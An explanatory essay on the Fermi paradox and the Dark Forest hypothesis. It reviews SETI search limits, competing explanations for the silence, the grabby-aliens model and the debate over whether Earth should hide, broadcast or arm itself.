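*Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot 2026) reports on searches of more than 70,000 stars, which found about 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. Fewer than 1 in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light years can have a transmitter that the searches would have detected. To be detected, a transmitter would have to use a narrow band of frequencies, point at Earth all the time and look as bright as about 2,300 of the old Arecibo radars. If transmitters pointed at Earth only 1 per cent of the time, the limit would weaken to about 1 star in 160.

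*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, November 2026) looked for signals spread over many frequencies, as most modern human transmissions are. The search found 51 convincing matches between a star and a radio source. Fifty of the stars were known natural emitters, and the remaining radio source turned out not to be at the star it had been matched with.

Croft's search would nonetheless have missed a civilisation like ours. For a typical star, it could detect a steady signal only if it was at least about a million times as strong as Earth's present leakage. Croft quotes an estimate that even a civilisation using as much energy as its planet receives in sunlight would leak only about a thousandth of the detectable amount.

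The limits are much stricter for civilisations on the scale of a galaxy. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that fewer than one in about 10¹⁷ stars, or roughly one large galaxy in a million, can host a civilisation that broadcasts by radio with the power of a whole galaxy. So we have evidence that enormous, conspicuous civilisations are rare, but we have hardly begun to check for modest ones.

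*Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025) suggested that 3I/ATLAS, an object passing through the solar system that year, might be a hostile probe, and linked the idea to the Dark Forest. Observations collected in *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) showed that it had the faint cloud and tail of an active comet. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) found no radio signal from it stronger than about a tenth of a watt.

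### Five explanations

The table lists five explanations for the silence, each of which allows for different traces.

| Hypothesis | Why we see nobody | What we might still find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding (the Dark Forest) | Civilisations keep quiet, and hunters destroy those that don't | Brief signals from young civilisations, or signs of an attack | An old civilisation that makes no effort to hide |
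| Berserkers | Self-copying machines destroy civilisations | Ruined planets, or machines in the solar system | Conspicuous civilisations surviving near one another |
| Zoo | Others know about us and keep out of sight | Debris from their industry | Signs that visitors once freely exploited Earth |
| Sustainability | Fast-growing civilisations collapse | Faint signals from small civilisations, or ruins of large ones | A civilisation that grew fast and lasted |
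| Rarity | Almost no civilisations arise, or they die young | Perhaps simple life | Several independent civilisations nearby |

Hiding, as Liu describes it, conflicts with his own second axiom, that civilisations keep growing. A civilisation can turn off its radio transmitters, but one that grew until it used much of its star's light would have trouble hiding the heat. It would have to limit its growth to stay hidden, unless it could disguise that heat or send it where nobody is looking. A Dark Forest is therefore easiest to reconcile with the infrared surveys if its civilisations stay small.

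The berserker hypothesis takes its name from Fred Saberhagen's stories, begun in the 1960s, about self-copying machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. A single launch could endanger everyone. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculated how rare launches must be if such machines have not already filled most of the universe. In his model, the machines could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and they leave every region they reach unable to produce people like us.

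If the machines spread at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had launched them. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. At either speed, ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent. The same figures apply to machines that are not built to do harm but use up whatever they find, because the model depends only on whether anyone can arise afterwards.

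The sustainability hypothesis of Haqq-Misra and Baum rules out lasting exponential growth, but slow growth can also fill a galaxy. A civilisation whose frontier advanced at 1 per cent of light speed would cross our galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age, even if every settled world kept a stable population. The first paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* therefore objects that the hypothesis confuses the growth of a population with its spread. The hypothesis could explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation stopped sending out colony ships altogether.

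The hypothesis is better at explaining why we see no huge energy users. *Against the Empire* (2008) contrasts interstellar empires, which we should probably have noticed by now, with compact civilisations like city-states, which our instruments might miss. A galaxy with many of these city-states would look much the same to us as an empty one.

### A zoo or nobody

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, thinks that either technological civilisations are rare or Earth is in a kind of zoo, deliberately left alone. Suppose one technological civilisation arises in our galaxy each year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist now, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light years away, so radio searches could easily have missed them all. But about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history. It would be strange if none had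 ever settled on Earth, unless somebody was protecting it.

Crawford chose these numbers to be optimistic. Baum and colleagues note that civilisations may be rare either because few form or because they soon destroy themselves. Short lives explain the lack of visitors only if almost every civilisation dies before it can send out a probe that copies itself.

If other civilisations are deliberately hiding from us, as the zoo hypothesis proposes, any one of them could reveal the secret. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, argues that they would all keep hiding only if one early, long-lived civilisation dominated the others, which is unlikely. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) finds this less of a problem, because self-copying probes could let a single civilisation control the whole region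 around us. That civilisation could protect us, but no one else could help us if it changed its mind.

*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) calls the zoo hypothesis untestable if the keepers deliberately hide. Crawford describes a possible way round this, which is to search the Moon's soil for tiny specks of unusual alloys. Mining and construction in space produce these specks, and starlight pushes some of them out between the stars. Even careful keepers might be unable to stop them from drifting into the solar system. Finding them would show that somebody had built things in space, though not that anyone was watching us.

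### Comparing hiding with absence

Silence does little to distinguish a Dark Forest from an empty galaxy, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a million hiding civilisations have arisen in our galaxy at a steady rate over 10 billion years, and each sent out signals that revealed it for 200 years before it learned to hide. A new one would appear every 10,000 years, so the chance that signals from one are passing Earth now is about 2 per cent. Even if our telescopes could pick up any such signal, the chance of silence would be about 98 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in an empty galaxy.

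A third possibility is that civilisations expand openly nearby, in which case we will assume we had a 95 per cent chance of noticing them. If the three possibilities seemed equally likely before anyone searched, we can use Bayes' rule to update them. We multiply each starting chance by the chance of silence if that possibility were true, then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Possibility | Before searching | Chance of silence if true | After finding nothing |
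|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | 33% | 100% | 49% |
| Civilisations are there but hide | 33% | 98% | 48% |
| Civilisations expand openly nearby | 33% | 5% | 2.5% |

The silence of the sky has almost ruled out open expansion, but it fits hiding and absence about equally well. If the two started out equally likely, astronomers would have to listen to the whole galaxy for about 7,000 years without hearing anything before absence became twice as likely as hiding. Someone who began by thinking either one ten times as likely as the other would therefore have almost no reason to change their mind today.

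Some writers have argued that finding alien life would be bad news for us, because it would suggest that life often begins but rarely goes on to spread through space. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) found that whether this follows depends critically on what one believed beforehand.

### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to infer more from the silence by combining it with the date at which humans appeared. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Once a grabby civilisation occupies a region, no civilisation like ours can arise there. They estimate each of the model's three parameters from something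 we can observe.

- **The number of hard steps, *n*.** A hard step is a stage of evolution that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* of them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ.
- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** Hanson and colleagues estimate this by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin.
- **The speed at which they expand.** This estimate relies on our not seeing any.

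To estimate *n*, they note that the steps tend to be evenly spaced on a planet where all of them succeed. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all, so the average gap should be 5.4 ÷ (*n* + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. They settle on six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

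If a civilisation can arise only after six hard steps, humans look surprisingly early. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million (10⁶) times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long, so most civilisations should arise in the very distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1 per cent of civilisations. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises independently must do so before then.

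Such civilisations can be common and still go unseen if they expand fast. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, one that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would reach us a billion years after its first light did, so we would have a long time to notice it. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the gap would be about 110 million years. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

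"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding, or "grabby", civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's assumed density of galaxies, neighbouring civilisations would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. If our descendants also spread out, they would meet a grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

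The model also implies that quiet civilisations are rare, unless very few of them ever become grabby. We should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of such a civilisation becoming grabby is below about 1 in 10,000. So if humanity has a good chance of spreading to other galaxies, we should expect to find no other civilisation in ours.

Critics have questioned the hard steps in particular. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the history of Earth's environment may explain the timing of human evolution without any very unlikely steps, though it does not claim to have disproved the older view. Without several hard steps, the date of our appearance is much less surprising, and we have less need of a deadline to explain it. The date is also less surprising if planets around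 small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that nearly all of those planets would have to be uninhabitable, including ocean worlds that avoid many of the usual problems.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes another criticism, arguing that machines might spread without changing how a region looks from far away. Hanson and colleagues accept that in this case we can't infer anything from our empty sky about how fast the machines expand. They suggest that astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky between occupied and empty regions.

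If the model is right, it is bad news for weaker civilisations, because the strongest ones would be those that never stopped expanding. But it does not predict what happens when one of them reaches an inhabited planet. It assumes that civilisations which haven't become grabby can't block one that has. Whether they die, live under its rule or keep some protected territory depends on everything that would restrain the stronger civilisation, which the model leaves out.

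### What Earth's survival shows

Some people find our survival reassuring. They reason that a powerful and hostile civilisation nearby would have destroyed us already, so our neighbours must be absent or harmless. Jebari and Asker's case for restraint rests on a similar inference.

The argument is stronger against conquest for resources than against attacks on possible rivals. A power that wanted Earth's land or materials could have come at any time in the past 4.5 billion years, and as Crawford points out, our evolutionary history shows that nobody took the planet over. But a power that attacks only possible rivals would have had no reason to act until humans developed technology. If it was waiting for radio signals, it has had about a century. Those signals had to reach it first, so even a strike at the speed of light could have arrived by now only from within 50 light years, a region with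 about 2,000 stars. A strike at a tenth of the speed of light could have come only from within about 9 light years, where there are about a dozen stars.

A deeper objection is that only survivors can make the argument. Suppose 1,000 young civilisations arise in each of two universes, and all of them survive in the peaceful one but only ten in the hostile one. Anyone who asks the question in either universe will find that their own planet has survived. Under what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, we reason as though we were picked at random from the people who exist in whichever universe is real. On that assumption, our survival is not evidence for either universe over the other.

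The rival self-indication assumption gives more weight to universes that contain more observers like us. If the peaceful and hostile universes seemed equally likely before, the peaceful one becomes 100 times as likely as the hostile one. But the assumption also gives more weight to universes in which civilisations arise often, where more of them may launch destructive machines.

Kipping works out the balance for the machines described above. Let λ be the rate at which galaxies launch them, and assume that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to λ. The share of the universe that remains untouched is e⁻ᵏλ, where *k* depends on how fast the machines spread and how long they have had. The number of observers like us is then proportional to

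λ × e⁻ᵏλ

This is largest when *k*λ = 1, and the machines have then filled 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent, of the universe. So even if we use the rule that lets us count our survival as evidence, we may still end up expecting a dangerous universe, with us in one of the untouched parts.

There is also reason to distrust this kind of argument. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* points out that a straightforward version of it predicts, with very high confidence, that we belong to a civilisation spanning the galaxy. We do not, so either almost no civilisation grows that large or the reasoning is flawed.

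Evidence from other planets would be less open to the survivors' objection, since we could exist whether or not life there had survived. Crawford suggests that if astronomers found rich life on many planets but no technology on any of them, we might suspect that civilisations were hiding. But that discovery would also fit a universe in which life is common and rarely develops radio technology.

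## Should the weaker side hide, call out or arm itself?

We can't tell from the silence whether anyone dangerous is out there, but we still have to decide how conspicuous to be. The best policy depends on why a stronger civilisation would attack. Against one that wants resources, it helps to be hard to rob or to have something to trade. Hiding does little good, because a civilisation that uses up every planet in its path will reach ours whether or not it knows about us. Against one that fears future rivals, hiding helps a lot, and so does being hard to wipe out. Weapons might stop an attacker that wants resources but would alarm one that fears rivals, and offering to trade would reveal our location to either.

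### When hiding pays

The Dark Forest combines two claims, that civilisations should keep quiet and that they should destroy whoever they find. changkun shows that the first is much easier to defend. A civilisation does better to hide when

added chance of discovery × added risk of extinction after discovery × loss from extinction > benefits of contact + cost of hiding

Broadcasting makes it more likely that someone finds the civilisation. If the loss from extinction is large, hiding can be the better choice even if only a few civilisations are hostile, most attacks fail, and no peaceful civilisation would strike out of fear.

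Suppose broadcasting would raise the chance of discovery over the next century from 1 to 3 per cent, and discovery would raise the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. Broadcasting then adds 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand, to the chance of extinction. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a 2 per cent chance of learning to cure it 50 years early would save an expected 10 million lives, which outweighs that loss.

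But suppose we also count everyone who might live in the next million years. At today's population and with 80-year lives, that is about 100 trillion people, and the expected loss rises to 100 billion lives, which hardly any benefit could outweigh. Even if broadcasting raised the chance of discovery by only one in a billion, the expected loss would be 5,000 lives.

By this reasoning, almost everything we do looks reckless. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, notes that an extreme policy of precaution would cover visible signs of civilisation and industrial gases in the air as well as radio. Astronomers also use powerful radars to track asteroids, so switching them off to hide might slightly raise the risk of extinction from an impact. A rule against any added risk would then forbid both using the radars and switching them off. changkun accepts that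 the model's conclusions are much less extreme for a civilisation willing to take a small risk with its survival to pursue other aims.

The formula also counts the benefits of contact for any civilisation that reveals itself, although a civilisation can hardly benefit unless someone finds it. If we correct this and ignore the burden of hiding, the chance of discovery doesn't affect the choice, because it multiplies the harm and the benefit equally. The choice depends only on whether contact would do more harm than good. "Probably nobody will hear us" is therefore a poor argument for sending a message, because a lower chance of being heard reduces the expected benefit in the same proportion as the expected harm.

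changkun assumes, too, that discovery makes extinction likelier. But a stronger civilisation might help a weaker one survive its own wars and diseases. Suppose those give us a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century, a hostile discoverer would destroy us 70 per cent of the time, and a friendly one would halve our other risks. If 5 per cent of discoverers are hostile, discovery lowers our chance of extinction to 8.4 per cent. If 10 per cent are hostile, it raises the chance to 11.8 per cent. In the first case, the larger the loss from extinction, the stronger the reason to broadcast.

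In changkun's first simulation, where a tenth of civilisations were hostile, the share that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less in every run. When none were hostile and contact was valuable enough, most kept broadcasting. In the second simulation, civilisations started out believing that almost nobody attacks, so they broadcast. Like humans, they had seen no attacks at that point, and most died before they had found anyone. The survivors learned to hide by seeing others destroyed. Hiding worked in both simulations partly because changkun made hidden civilisations much harder to find, so it may not help Earth as much.

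### The dispute over messages

In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake sent the Arecibo broadcast, which Diamond condemned, towards a star cluster tens of thousands of light years away. Drake later said he regretted it, according to *Reviewing METI* (Gertz, 2016). The argument became more urgent when the psychologist Douglas Vakoch and the astronomer Seth Shostak proposed sending powerful signals to the nearest stars. The board of the SETI Institute, a research organisation named after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, rejected the plan. Gertz was on that board. Vakoch then founded METI International to send messages without the institute.

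In February 2015, researchers and others who opposed such messages issued a public statement. The signatories included the physicist Paul Davies, the businessman Elon Musk, and the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, who had called for patience and wide discussion before anyone transmitted. METI International went ahead in 2017 and sent prime numbers and 36 pieces of music to Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. The message has not arrived yet, and Benford (2017), in *Whispering At The Stars*, doubted that it would be detectable.

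Gertz argues that nobody knows how dangerous messaging is, so nobody can call the danger small. He compares its supporters to someone who knows nothing about mushrooms and eats whichever looks delicious. But ignorance alone doesn't favour silence, because contact might also be wonderful. His better argument is that if we wait, we can still send a message later, but we can never recall one we have sent. Waiting also loses little, since the stars will still be there and our searches are improving quickly. He adds that a few radio astronomers have no right to decide for everybody, including people not yet born.

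He also accuses the senders of having no plan to detect a reply. A reply from 29 light years away could arrive any time from 58 years after the message was sent, and catching it would take several telescopes around the world watching that star for years. Arecibo, the transmitter that Vakoch and Shostak wanted to use, collapsed in 2020.

Vakoch mainly argues, in Haqq-Misra's summary, that we may never hear anything if we only listen. Any civilisation we could contact is probably more advanced than we are, and may have stopped using radio in ways that leak into space. It may also be waiting for us to transmit first, as in some versions of the zoo hypothesis, which Gertz accepts as plausible. On this view, the younger civilisation has to start the exchange. Gertz replies that if all the older civilisations are staying silent, they may have a good reason.

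In comments quoted by NASA Watch's *We just sent a message to try to talk to aliens*, Vakoch also argues that people who search for signals have already accepted the risk of sending them, because nobody could prevent "a cacophony of responses from Earth" if a search succeeded. This weakens the case for searching freely but banning messages, although a reply, unlike an unprompted message, would go to a civilisation we knew something about.

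In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012), Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues support continuing to send messages that are harder to detect than the radio signals already leaking from Earth, because these messages add little risk and may interest the public in science. They reach no verdict on stronger messages, because nobody can estimate how extraterrestrials would respond.

Lone Signal, a company that sent messages into space, paid for the study and asked for its transmitter to be included. The study found that even a receiver covering a square kilometre could detect the company's signal only out to 1.5 light years, about a third of the way to the nearest star. So the messages the study defends most confidently are safe largely because nobody is likely to receive them.

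In his later paper, Haqq-Misra objects to banning messages until we know more. He thinks only discovering extraterrestrials could tell us whether contact would be good, so the ban would last until a search succeeded. He offers a formal proof that the question is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer it. He restates it as a question about whether a computer program will ever stop, which is undecidable in general. But we can restate easy questions the same way, so the proof doesn't show that the question about contact is undecidable.

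His informal point is stronger, though evidence short of contact could still change the odds. For example, finding the ruins of several civilisations that had all died suddenly would be a good reason to keep quiet. Gertz would also accept a very long ban, because he wants us to listen for decades or centuries before we send anything. Haqq-Misra describes a compromise in which people may search and send until either succeeds, and then stop sending while the world discusses what to do.

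### Is it too late to hide?

Supporters of messaging often reply that an advanced civilisation must already know about us. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away instruments like our best current or planned ones could detect various signs of human technology.

| Sign of technology | Greatest distance at which it is detectable, in light years |
|---|---|
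| Radar used to study planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| Radio signals to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution, at its 1980 peak | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, slightly too far for a civilisation like ours there to detect our phone networks. To detect our pollution, it would need about 300 hours with a large space telescope that we have not yet built. The first two figures are also distances that our signals have not yet travelled, because we have not been transmitting them for long enough.

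A far more powerful civilisation could build bigger receivers. A receiver's range grows with the square root of its collecting area, so detecting our phone networks from 100 light years away would take 625 times the area that Sheikh and colleagues assumed, or about 20 square kilometres of dishes. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that one square kilometre would be enough to detect the steady carrier wave of a single television station from 50 light years away. That would be a modest project for a civilisation able to attack us.

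However, our radio signals have reached only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's stars. They have been travelling for about a century, and Gertz estimates that 12,000 to 15,000 stars lie within 100 light years, far fewer than one in a million of the stars in the galaxy. If we stopped transmitting today, the signals already sent would keep spreading as a shell about 100 light years thick. A civilisation 1,000 light years away would have about a century to notice them, starting some 900 years from now, and would miss them if it was looking elsewhere during that time.

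Life on Earth has been visible for much longer. Oxygen built up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and light carrying that sign of life crossed the galaxy long ago. So it is far too late to hide from a power that looks for living planets because it wants to settle one. But a power that looks for technology because it fears rivals can have learned about ours only if it is within about 100 light years or has a sentinel nearby. Hiding is mainly a defence against this second kind of power, and that is where the claim that it's too late to hide is weakest.

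Some supporters of messaging think a civilisation could use its own star's gravity as a lens to pick up even our weak leakage. Gertz replies that such a telescope would line up with Earth at most once per 13,000-year orbit, so a civilisation would need millions of them. One with self-copying machines might have that many.

The risk from planetary radars is the hardest to dismiss. Arecibo's radar concentrated its power in about a hundred-millionth of the sky, but a beam that narrow can still cross the paths of up to 300 stars within 12,000 light years. Gertz suggests switching such radars off whenever their target passes in front of a nearby star or the plane of the galaxy. This would remove much of the risk and still let astronomers track most asteroids most of the time.

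### Weapons, settlements and allies

A weaker people could also arm itself to make an attack too dangerous. But in the version of changkun's model with unequal sides, a slightly dangerous people is less safe than a harmless one, so arming raises the risk of attack until the people is strong enough to deter it.

The weaker side would do better to spread out before arming itself. Suppose it founds enough settlements to cut the stronger side's chance of destroying it from 99 to 60 per cent. If it then builds weapons with a 5 per cent chance of destroying the stronger side, that side attacks only when it puts the chance of being attacked above 42 per cent. Without the settlements, the threshold would be 3 per cent. But spreading out may require fast ships, and Korhonen, though he considers messages a fairly low risk, warns that starships would alarm others because they can serve as weapons. Settlements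 around our own Sun would look less threatening, but they would not survive a power that took all the sunlight.

The neighbour most likely to feel threatened may not be very powerful. Korhonen argues that a civilisation living around a single star has the most to fear from others, because one attack could destroy it. Weapons meant to deter a far more powerful civilisation might therefore provoke one closer to our own strength. A deterrent also works only if the other side knows about it, so a civilisation that relies on one has to give up hiding.

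Allies could make an attack riskier without requiring us to become so strong ourselves. changkun finds that each ally makes attacking less attractive, and that with enough allies, an attacker does better to hold back whatever the target does. If each ally had only a 10 per cent chance of destroying the attacker, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed, acting independently, would be 65 per cent. But to recruit allies we would first have to reveal ourselves to strangers. If each of ten strangers had a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and hostile strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one would destroy us would be 52 per cent. Allies many light years away would also arrive too late to defend us, so they could deter an attacker only if it believed they would avenge us.

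The weaker side might instead protect itself by being useful to others, through trade or by producing information they want. Shostak has suggested sending extraterrestrials the contents of the internet. Gertz, a businessman, thinks this would give away everything we could sell. He would send a few samples, such as some Beethoven and Maxwell's equations but not yet Einstein's, and let the other side bargain for the rest. If extraterrestrials already had the whole archive, they would need us only for whatever we produced next.

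### What the rules cover

No law or treaty forbids sending messages to the stars, a gap that Gertz (2016) complains about in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*. Senders normally need a radio licence, but licensing exists mainly to prevent interference with other users. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their citizens' activities in space but does not mention messages to extraterrestrials.

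The main guidance comes from the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent organisation of space experts. In 1989 it adopted principles for handling a discovery, which it revised in 2010 and replaced in June 2026. Under the current version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), researchers should check a possible discovery thoroughly, then report a confirmed one promptly to the public, other scientists and the United Nations. Under the declaration, nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place, but the procedure for those consultations is left to a separate agreement.

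These principles do not bind governments or private senders and, according to a footnote, do not cover messages sent before a confirmed discovery. Gertz argued in 2016 that a rule against unauthorised replies must surely apply to first messages too, but the academy has explicitly left that question open. In 2000 it tried to involve governments by presenting the United Nations with a proposal for deciding internationally on such messages. According to *METI* (2017), a letter signed by Benford, Benford, Brin and colleagues, the UN "noted the report and filed it".

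Voluntary restraint fails if even one group breaks it. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) calls messaging a commons problem, because a few individuals may decide the course of history for everyone. If 100 groups could each send a powerful message, and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of deciding to do so, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one would, even though nearly all of them would rather wait.

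Gertz wants governments to make it a crime to send any deliberate message stronger than the signals Earth already leaks. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think nobody could enforce a ban on all transmissions. But the most powerful signals need large, expensive dishes, and Gertz expects the people who run them would refuse to help commit a crime. A ban might therefore stop the messages most likely to reach someone, even if it let through weak ones that add little to the existing leakage.
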